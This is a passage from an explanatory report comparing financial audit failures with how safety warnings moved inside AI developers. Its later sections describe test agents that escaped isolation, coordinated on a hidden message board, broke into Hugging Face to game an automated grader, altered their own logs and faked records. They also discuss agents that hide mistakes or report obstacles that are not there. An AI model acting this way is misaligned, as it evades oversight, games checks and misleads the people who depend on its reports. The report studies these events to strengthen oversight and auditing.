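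### Sanctions and rulings since Wirecard's collapse

Germany's audit regulator, APAS, decided in April 2023 that EY had breached its duties in auditing Wirecard for 2016, 2017 and 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of public-interest companies for two years, though EY could renew existing contracts (Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures*). EY had earned nearly €10 million from auditing Wirecard over a decade. Reports differ on the fines for five current and former employees. Compliance Chief 360's *EY Germany Fined Over Wirecard Audits* gives a range of €23,000 to €300,000, while The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023) reports fines of up to €500,000 each.

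APAS did not formally decide whether EY had acted negligently or intentionally, and a great deal of money depends on the answer. In October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that shareholders could not pursue EY in the collective case over Wirecard's false accounts. Under the law that applied, the collective procedure covers false information given to the market, and Wirecard had published the accounts (dpa-AFX, *Wirecard-Skandal*, 2026). Investors can still sue EY individually.

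The court indicated that investors can hold EY liable only by proving that it intentionally caused harm in a way that offends good morals, according to *Anlegerklagen in Sachen Wirecard* (2026), a press release from the investors' lawyers, Schirp Schmidt-Morsbach. The firm believes it can meet that standard, and it welcomed the ruling because courts in Munich can now resume the suits that had been on hold.

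Wirecard's insolvency administrator, who is seeking €1.5 billion, has had more success. In December 2025, the same court ordered EY to open its files on the audits and its forensic investigation (heise online's *Wirecard scandal*). A verdict on Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, who denies involvement, is due on January 14, 2027 (finanzen.at's *Wirecard* (2026)).

### What inspectors find

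Wirecard could be an exception, so it helps to look at ordinary audits. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the largest audit firms every year. The most serious kind of finding it publishes is that an auditor lacked enough evidence to support its opinion, which does not mean the accounts were wrong.

Inspectors made this finding in 26% of the Big Four audits they examined in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The 2025 rates were 5% each for Deloitte and EY, 9% for PwC and 13% for KPMG (Flook, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). The rates for the next two firms were far higher, at 33% for Grant Thornton and 34% for BDO.

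*Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) suggests that the improvement in the Big Four's inspection results may be too good to be true. If the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 deficiency rate would have been 14% to 17%. EY's rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years. The PCAOB published a study explaining the previous year's smaller improvement but did not explain this one. It also dated the four firms' reports over nine weeks instead of on the same day, which could mean that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings.

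The post puts the odds that chance alone explains the fall from 2024 to 2025 at one in 14,000, but that figure doesn't show whether audits improved, inspectors became more lenient, or the audits selected for inspection were easier. The post acknowledges that the suggestion that the board removed findings is speculation, because the process is secret. By law, inspectors' criticisms of a firm's quality controls also stay secret unless the firm fails to deal with them within 12 months, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on KPMG.

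In the UK, FRC inspectors examined 116 audits in 2025/26 and rated 79% as good or needing only limited improvement, unchanged from a year earlier. That share was at least 89% at each of the Big Four, 83% across the six largest firms and 46% across the others, though the last figure covers only 13 audits. The number of audits needing significant improvement fell from ten to three. The UK and US figures are not comparable because the two regulators grade audits differently.

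The most common weakness concerned impairment, or whether an asset is still worth its value in the accounts. Inspectors found fault in 49% of the audits where they looked at this, usually because the auditor had not tested or challenged managers' assumptions enough. Those assumptions are forecasts of how well the business will do, so an auditor who accepts them too easily will also tend to miss signs that the company is failing.

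### Who pays the auditor

The client pays the auditor, so an auditor who objects too often may lose the work. Approving bad accounts usually does the auditor no harm, because most companies with bad accounts do not collapse. Even the audit committee, which appoints the auditor, hears about the auditor's work partly from managers the auditor has annoyed.

Brackley and colleagues add that the Big Four in the UK earn 75% to 85% of their revenue from services other than audit, which gives them a further reason to stay on good terms with companies. Between 2015 and 2022, fines for poor audits came to only 0.16% of these firms' revenue and 0.85% of their profits.

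However, an audit firm's main asset is its reputation, so it has a strong reason to avoid a notorious failure. Arthur Andersen did not survive the Enron scandal, and EY lost large German clients, including Commerzbank, after the Wirecard scandal. This risk restrains individual partners less, because each has a few clients to please and will probably never audit a company that fails as Wirecard did.

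Most evidence on how payment affects auditors is hard to interpret, because companies choose their auditors and dishonest companies may choose lenient ones. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues avoided this problem in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), which reports a two-year randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator.

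The experiment covered 473 factories and moved 233 of them, chosen at random, to a different system:

- The researchers and the regulator assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

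Under the old system, the audit reports were unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but repeat measurements put the share at 59%. A suspicious number of the reported readings fell just below the limit.

Auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading falsely under the new system than when factories chose them. (Harvard Business School's summary of *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* says auditors chosen by the factory were 80% more likely to report a falsely rosy picture. That understates the result, because an 80% drop under the new system means they were five times as likely to do so under the old one.) Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the difference came from the incentives rather than the auditors' characters.

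The factories then cut their emissions by a modest 0.21 or so standard deviations on average, with most of the fall at the worst polluters. Honest reports therefore changed what managers did, presumably because the regulator could punish a factory it knew was breaking the rules.

The experiment is strong evidence that letting a company choose and pay its own auditor can corrupt the audit, but the effect may be smaller for company accounts. Gujarat's auditors charged very low fees and had little reputation to protect, whereas a large accounting firm risks lawsuits and lost clients. Someone else can repeat a pollution reading the same week, whereas the value of a half-built hospital is a matter of judgement. The experiment also changed the choice of auditor, the payment, the checking and later the bonus together, so nobody can tell which change matters most.

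Regulators already do a version of the repeat check for listed companies by inspecting some audits. But inspectors mainly review the auditor's files, and a file full of forged confirmations can look complete. The checkers in Gujarat repeated the measurements at the chimney, and the equivalent at Wirecard would have been to telephone OCBC.

Assigning auditors to listed companies would have drawbacks too. A random draw could give a bank an audit firm with no banking specialists, and whoever set the fees could set them too low for thorough work. Starting with the repeat checks would be cheaper. A regulator could pick a few companies at random each year and confirm their cash balances directly with their banks, regardless of who hired the auditor.

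### Audit reform in 2026

Neither Britain nor the United States is moving in that direction. After Carillion collapsed, UK governments spent years preparing a bill that would have created a new audit regulator with stronger powers and made it easier to hold directors to account for company reports. The government abandoned it on January 20, 2026, eight years after the collapse, because it would have cost large companies too much, according to ICAEW's *Government abandons Audit Reform Bill* (2026). Three days later, a group of investor and business organisations wrote to the business secretary that the decision made it more likely that other companies would collapse without adequate warning (Bloomberg Law's *UK Groups Warn Axing Audit Reform Risks More Corporate Collapses* (2026)).

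The FRC therefore continues with the powers it has. In 2026 it also shifted its focus to audit firms' own quality systems and reduced the scope of its inspections at smaller firms, although those firms had the weakest results.

In 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that part. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the PCAOB, has since replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary cases against auditors in 2025, down from 51 in 2024, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

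With less pressure from regulators, audit committees have more reason to question their auditors directly. US law keeps the inspection process secret, but a firm may still discuss its own results with a client. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post suggests that a committee ask its auditor which findings were in the draft inspection report but not the published one, and whether the firm asked to have them removed.

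## How warnings travelled inside AI companies

An accounting firm checks an AI developer's accounts but not its models, so a warning about a dangerous model usually has to get through the developer's own staff, managers and directors. Outsiders can follow such warnings best at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, because a dispute over its board, a trial and a serious security incident have made internal events public. Other developers may have worse histories that outsiders haven't seen.

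### What OpenAI's directors did not know in 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid". He returned to the job less than a week later. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who had removed him, gave her reasons on a podcast six months afterwards, as NBC San Diego reports in *Former OpenAI board member explains why CEO Sam Altman was fired*.

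Toner said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had sometimes lied to it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the directors in advance, and they found out on Twitter. Altman did not tell them that he owned the company's startup fund. Toner also said that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes.

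The last of these matters most for warnings, because a director who wrongly believes that a safety check exists has no reason to ask for one. By contrast, a manager could honestly have thought ChatGPT too minor to report to the board, since OpenAI presented it as a research preview.

According to Toner, Altman had an innocent-sounding explanation for each case, and the directors lost trust in him only after years of such cases. In October 2023 two executives went around Altman and brought the directors screenshots and documents they had not felt comfortable sharing before. Until then the information had stopped at the third step of a warning's path, where managers pass it to the board.

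In 2026, Toner, her fellow director Tasha McCauley and Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time of the dismissal, testified about what the directors had not known, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Altman testified that he had not been trying to deceive the board. The verdict went to OpenAI, but it did not settle how candid Altman had been, because Musk's suit accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. Toner and McCauley had their vote to dismiss Altman to defend, and he had his reputation. But a board can lack information it needs whether or not anyone meant to mislead it.

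In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive can safely keep quiet because the board cannot punish him for it. OpenAI's directors did dismiss their chief executive, but he was reinstated in less than a week. Dismissal is a weak threat when staff and investors want to keep the chief executive.

OpenAI now has a Safety and Security Committee on the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which formally controls the business. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board, but he may attend every board meeting of the for-profit company and see the information it gets about AI safety decisions, according to Fortune (2025).

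Kolter testified at the same trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes this testimony and adds that Kolter reported no pushback. So directors at an AI developer can act on warnings, but only if the warnings reach them. The committee's members are part-time, and in September 2026 the campaign found no public evidence that they had their own staff to help them oversee the company.

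### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards and put them in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through an internal file service, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

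OpenAI's August 26 technical report gives the dates of the signs that came before the attack. The last column of the table matches each sign to a step in a warning's path: noticing, reporting, passing on, understanding and acting.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff did | Where the warning stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Agents reached the internet against the rules and used an improvised message board | An internal team noticed both | Reporting: the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know of the message board |
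| June 27 | A security monitoring tool raised an alert | On-call staff traced the activity to a hacking test and the message board, and advised that the test need not stop | Acting |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff found that someone had administrator-level control of the file service | They took it offline, cut off the agents' access and rebuilt it | Understanding |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resumed | | Acting |
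| July 8 to 13 | Agents regained internet access on July 8 and were inside Hugging Face's systems from July 11 | Nothing, as they did not know | Noticing |
| July 16 and 17 | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | They contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected | Noticing |
| July 19 to 21 | The monitoring tool raised another alert | They investigated, connected it to Hugging Face on July 20 and went public the next day | It got through, six days after the intrusion |

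The first break-in at Hugging Face came 46 days after the date in the first row. During that time, at least two groups of OpenAI staff knew about the message board. On-call staff identified it on June 27, but eight days later, according to the report, its existence was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. The information had to pass from the people who handled one alert to the people who handled the next, not up through many layers of management, so a calculation based on management layers does not describe this loss well.

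The leaders who dealt with the July 5 incident treated it as a security fault. They blocked the weakness, told the software's supplier, and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. But rebuilding a server does not change agents that have learned to cooperate against the rules, and by July 8 agents had found another way to leave each other messages. Expecting this required knowing how the models had been behaving, which was the responsibility of other teams. OpenAI's report acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. At the Post Office, too, the auditor's doubts about Horizon and the prosecutions seemed to be matters for different departments.

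The technical report says that, with hindsight, some of these signs "could have" prompted an earlier response. OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says "should have" and lists weak escalation among the causes. In the staff's defence, models often find unintended ways to score well in training, and OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of those it has seen. Not For Private Gain quotes one employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

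That remark is both a defence and a fair description of what Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. Each earlier escape had ended without a disaster, so the next one looked familiar. On-call staff also had much less to lose by stopping than refinery managers do, because a developer who stops one test run loses some time and computing power. Even a small chance that the alert was serious should therefore have been enough reason to stop.

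The only detailed account of these early signs is OpenAI's own. OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, so no independent group has published a check of what staff knew in May and June.

OpenAI's automated monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, did not run on these tests. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour. Monitoring can also only alert people to a problem, not determine how they respond. On June 27 an alert did reach people, who looked into it and let the test go on.

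### Employees who had complained about the tests

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the incident to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report republished by DT Next. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed.

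The employees are anonymous, and the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright. But its reporters saw the messages, and the complaint matches what OpenAI later admitted about its monitors. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes such concerns seriously, has internal channels for them, and recognises "a need to move faster". If the report is right, this warning got further than any in the table. People who understood the tests put it in writing, and it reached executives who could have acted.

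Outsiders also had trouble getting warnings through. In September 2026 the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose a user's private ChatGPT conversations. The report sat in OpenAI's official reporting system until one of the researchers directly contacted the company's security chief and friends who worked there. If a reporting system works only for people with friends inside the company, most warnings from strangers will be missed.

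Other warnings did change decisions. By late September OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and said it would not release a new one, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns. But it did so after the attack on Hugging Face had made the danger obvious, so these decisions are weak evidence of how it would treat a concern that had not yet come true.

The emails described the danger beforehand, and staff came across the message board twice. Both facts count against OpenAI's managers, but whether they also count against its directors depends on what the directors knew.

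### When the directors heard

No public source shows whether anyone told OpenAI's directors about the signs in May, June or early July. The technical report says the teams handling the incident reported regularly to "executive leadership". It describes the Safety and Security Committee's general role but does not say when the committee learned anything. Not For Private Gain also looked for an answer and found none.

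The first dated public mention of the committee in connection with the incident seems to be OpenAI's July 24 statement that its review had "oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" (Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026)). By then Hugging Face had known for four days and the public for three. The committee may have heard much earlier, but the statement describes what directors did once the attack was public. Similarly, Blue Bell's minutes first show a discussion of listeria after a recall had begun.

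A board cannot reasonably be expected to hear of every alert. The June 27 decision was the kind that on-call staff make all the time, and a committee of part-time directors could not have reviewed it. The case of July 5 is different because an OpenAI test had led to an administrator-level compromise of an internal service, and the company resumed the same kind of test two days later. The committee could delay a model's release, so it had an obvious interest in the decision to resume, and a short message would have let its chair ask what had changed.

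The missing date could have legal consequences. In the second Boeing case, a warning counted as a red flag only if the directors had seen it, so it would be hard to sue directors for ignoring July 5 if they never heard about it. More details may come out, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident and that other states have asked it to preserve documents.

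### Three dismissals in October 2026

At the start of October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Mikita Balesni had also taken part in it. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information, but it has not published the details. What it told each of them is known only from their own accounts, which are collected in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) and other reports.

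| Employee | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the employee | The employee's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to mean that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared any |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | The company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it |

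Korbak believes the real reason for the firing was that he had been warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear policy violations. According to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also referred to a further breach of trust that the employees' statements leave out, but did not say whether it had told the employees what the breach was.

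On October 8 Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two advisory groups. In it they deny having given the press a story about OpenAI's Astra model. They say that rumours about a board-level memo have been circulating, and that nobody at the company ever raised the matter with them. According to the letter, Wang opened one sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

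The letter also asks OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and both could be partly true. A company that gives auditors its internal records needs rules about what staff may tell them, and breaking such rules can justify dismissal. But according to the letter, the company was still working out its policies during the investigation. If so, Korbak could have believed he was following the rules while OpenAI believed he was breaking them.

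Whether someone raises the next warning depends more on what colleagues believe happened than on what did happen. Morrison and Milliken described how employees draw conclusions, sometimes wrongly, from how others are treated, and then keep quiet. OpenAI's staff saw three safety researchers leave in one week, two of whom had just helped investigate the company's worst incident, and got no explanation they could check. Even if OpenAI had good reasons, a cautious engineer would hesitate to phone METR. According to the letter, former colleagues are already afraid to speak, though its authors have an interest in saying so and no one has measured this fear.

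Before the dismissals, researchers at OpenAI seem to have had unusual freedom. Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad that he was allowed to say so. According to the letter, Balesni had discussed his work on keeping models open to monitoring with board members and top executives. So directors could hear about at least one subject directly from the people who worked on it. This route depends on individual researchers and their contacts, and the company lost one of those researchers when it dismissed Balesni.

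### Thresholds that discourage candour

A company's own safety rules can also put pressure on the people who report test results. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy that sets out the protections the company thinks its models need as they become more dangerous. Earlier versions required Anthropic to have stricter protections in place or hold back once a model reached a certain level of capability.

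Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, gave his personal view of it in an early 2026 post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the policy's next level within two years, which would have required protecting them from hackers backed by governments. Karnofsky (2026) saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, or nearly so, perhaps for years. He writes that the company's risk assessment therefore felt "subject to distortive pressures". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a threshold had been crossed, because crossing it would set off very burdensome measures.

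This can affect a result without anyone lying. Suppose a model scores 60 on a test with a threshold of 50. Analysts still have to decide which questions to drop as faulty, how to grade partial answers, and how much to adjust for help the model received. If five such decisions each lower the score by a defensible 5%, the final score is about 46 (60 × 0.95⁵), which is below the threshold. Each decision would pass review on its own, and the directors would see only the final score.

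Similarly, staff at Credit Suisse switched to a milder test when they faced a breached limit. Anthropic's analysts would have been under more pressure, since a breach could have stopped the company's main work.

The pressure Karnofsky describes does not prove that anyone changed a result. He had also spent about a year arguing for the looser policy that his post defends, so the claim helps his case. Still, it is an awkward claim for someone in his position to make about his own employer, and it fits research finding that managers elsewhere slant their reports most when a project is large and important.

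There is also evidence that an AI company can act before a risk is confirmed. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter protections in place for a model because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Karnofsky writes that more than nine months later, after a large trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The company had erred on the side of caution, to its own disadvantage in some respects. This case probably differed because the company could meet the stricter requirements. Karnofsky credits the earlier threshold with getting many departments to work together on preventing misuse, and doubts they would have done so otherwise.

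In 2026 OpenAI rated its Astra model's cyber capabilities as critical, the highest level in its framework, although this meant slowing training. But it did so after the attack on Hugging Face, when a lower rating would have been hard to defend.

Thresholds therefore seem to support honest reporting when a company can accept the consequences of crossing them, and to undermine it otherwise. The new Anthropic policy relies more on published risk reports and outside review and less on fixed consequences. That gives analysts less reason to distort a result, but it also removes the rule that would have forced the company to respond. A warning might not have reached the board intact under the old policy, whereas directors may now get an accurate one and still decide to continue.

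### When the AI does the work

So far, the people who could have raised the alarm were employees. Developers now leave much of their research to AI agents, so a model may be the first to find a problem, and there may be nobody reading what it writes.

An agent might also do poor work without saying so. DT Next reports that OpenAI's systems have hidden their mistakes and made up data. If a safety team gave an agent a list of experiments, the agent might abandon methods that work and report obstacles that don't exist.

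An open refusal would itself be a warning, because a person would see it and have to decide what to do. Poor work that looks like honest effort gives nobody a reason to investigate. A team that gets five results when it should have got ten may conclude that the problem is hard or that a method doesn't work, and report that to its managers in good faith. The board would then be misinformed even if every later step in the reporting worked perfectly.

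Only someone who knows the work well can recognise a false obstacle. As developers hand over more of their research, fewer people will know it that well.

In the weeks after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios. Not For Private Gain says that the Anthropic and Meta models had accidentally been left in an environment that was not sealed off.

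In a test that goes wrong like this, the model may be the first to detect a warning sign. OpenAI's summary describes an agent that was planning to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and noted in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. It paused, but carried on after another agent wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. A human tester with the same doubt might have called a colleague, but here the only reply came from another agent, and nobody at OpenAI knew of the doubt at the time.

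Agents can also damage the evidence that investigators need. At OpenAI, some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked on altering the logs of their own actions, because they expected an automated grader to mark them down for cheating. Axios reported that agents also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems, including credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool. Wells Fargo's managers could leave a number out of a presentation, but they could not easily rewrite the personnel files it came from.

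The same records also contain objections. OpenAI's summary quotes agents that came across the message board and declined to take part. One wrote in its reasoning that what the others were doing was "clearly unethical". Another posted its refusal on the board, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data. In the interviews by Milliken and colleagues, most employees who had kept quiet thought that colleagues knew of the same problem and were uneasy too. The agents put their objections in writing in July, while the attack was under way, but on a message board that OpenAI's incident leaders did not know about and in reasoning that its monitors were not reading.

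## Outside audits of AI developers

Nobody outside OpenAI could see the agents' objections during the attack. Afterwards the company let three outside researchers read many of the agents' records and publish what they found. Checks like this are the closest thing AI developers have to an external audit. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has done many such checks and often discloses the terms of its access.

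### METR's report on four companies

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to some unpublished information, such as how their staff used those models. METR looked at what the models could do, whether they pursued aims their developers had not intended, and how well the companies monitored them.

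METR concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. Two months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched the agents itself, so this was not quite what METR had described. But the agents worked together for days without OpenAI's staff noticing, so METR's conclusion looks like a fair public warning.

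A director at one of the four companies would still have found it hard to use, because "plausibly" covers a wide range of probabilities and the companies had not agreed on a level of risk at which they would stop.

METR has also recorded 44 cases in which agents built by the big AI companies defied users' wishes, escaped from a test environment or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The true number is probably higher. As with hotline reports, a high count may mean only that companies looked harder or told METR more.

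### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of their investigation as well as its findings. OpenAI first offered them two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They took no fee, interviewed nine staff and received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

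OpenAI decided which period was in scope, and most of the work concerned July 7 to 13. According to Greenblatt (2026), the agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had got into the company's own systems, how well the company had investigated and planned its repairs, or the message boards that agents had used during training since May. A director trying to find out why nobody had acted on the earlier signs would have needed this information.

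OpenAI could also redact any information that was not already public. The investigators kept the right to describe their scope and terms in general. They stated at the start of their report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers therefore know whether something important is missing, though not always what it is.

The investigators had far more material than three people could read in six days, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes a passage saying that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". The investigators mostly used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, even though that model had done roughly 5% of what they were investigating. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious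 code under a misleading description, and the agent that reviewed its transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators saw no evidence that the reviewing agent had deliberately played it down.

The attackers had also tampered with some of the evidence. More than 7% of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent's commands had done, though all the fakes the investigators saw were small, obvious tests. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the main model involved, so the investigators could not give it a slightly different task to see whether it behaved the same way.

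Despite these limits, the investigators explained why the agents had attacked. Many had been given impossible tasks, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. Anyone deciding whether it was safe to resume the tests would have needed to know this.

### How this differs from an audit of accounts

| Step | Audit of a company's accounts | METR's work at AI developers |
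|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | A full year's accounts | Particular models or questions, agreed with the company |
| Standard | Accounting rules and auditing standards | Mostly the assessor's own judgement |
| Access | The auditor decides what evidence it needs, and can withhold a clean opinion without it | The company decides what to provide |
| Who chooses and pays | The audit committee chooses, and the company pays | The company agrees to take part, and METR takes no fee |
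| Who receives the report | Shareholders and the public, with more detail for the audit committee | The company, and the public once the company has cleared it |
| What follows from a bad result | A modified opinion or no opinion, which can alarm lenders and regulators | Nothing automatic |

OpenAI says it has given some outside testers early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards and, for several organisations, the models' written reasoning. Testers can learn things from this material that they could not learn by chatting with the finished product. But the material concerns only the model, so an assessor cannot tell from it whether staff respond to alerts or who decides to restart a test.

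The greatest difference is probably the company's control over publication. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post before publication. To its credit, METR disclosed this at the top of the post, but no company's press office approves its auditor's opinion. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it reports outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. In October 2026 METR and Redwood reported weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors its agents, but according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received the full report and the public received only a broad summary.

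METR has a weaker financial conflict of interest than an accounting firm. Donations fund it, and according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no payment for assessments. Companies supply access and computing, which the Hugging Face investigators valued at about $400,000 at list prices, but METR does not profit from this.

Under the old system in Gujarat, however, factories both chose and paid their auditors, and refusing a fee removes only the second pressure. A company may still deny future access to an assessor who embarrasses it. METR has not obviously held back because of this, since its May conclusion was unwelcome to all four companies, but a weaker organisation might.

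Wirecard collapsed within days of EY's refusal to sign its accounts, but after METR's May report the four companies could go on using agents as before. No lender's contract or stock exchange rule depends on METR's findings.

### Proposed standards

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to press for independent audits of AI developers. Brundage and 47 co-authors proposed four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4, in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor.

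The levels show how much confidence a reader can place in an audit. Two assessors might both report that they found no serious problem, one after a week with a finished model and the other after a year with the company's records. At present, a reader has to look in the footnotes to learn the difference.

Brundage and his co-authors recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Fortune (2026) describes AAL-1 as similar to the outside testing that AI companies already use. The baseline would therefore require little change at OpenAI or Anthropic, and more at developers that allow no outside testing.

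*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes more ambitious audits, which would check a developer's own claims about safety and security and cover the whole organisation, including how it uses models internally and makes decisions about safety. An auditor with that remit could have asked who at OpenAI knew about the message board on July 5 and whether anyone told the directors. Nobody asked OpenAI those questions under the terms of the Hugging Face investigation.

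METR's proposals concentrate on loss of control. It wants to study a developer's internal incidents, whether agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research. For the worst incidents, it wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

Other researchers have rated the safety frameworks in which developers describe how they will manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, including some on governance. It gave G42 half marks for reporting to a governance board made up of managers. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

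These results are poor, but they only measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises. G42's mark also suggests that the raters were generous about oversight. Someone has to go inside a company to find out whether it keeps its promises, which was the idea behind the next proposal.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, the evaluators would check that the company follows the safety practices it claims to, report incidents, and help assess its models and how it trains them. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on September 12.

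On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes at length the statements in which OpenAI and the assessors describe the terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with agreed models, periods and questions |
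| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) so far | One training run; the scope of a second assessment, on monitoring, is not settled |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | About six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

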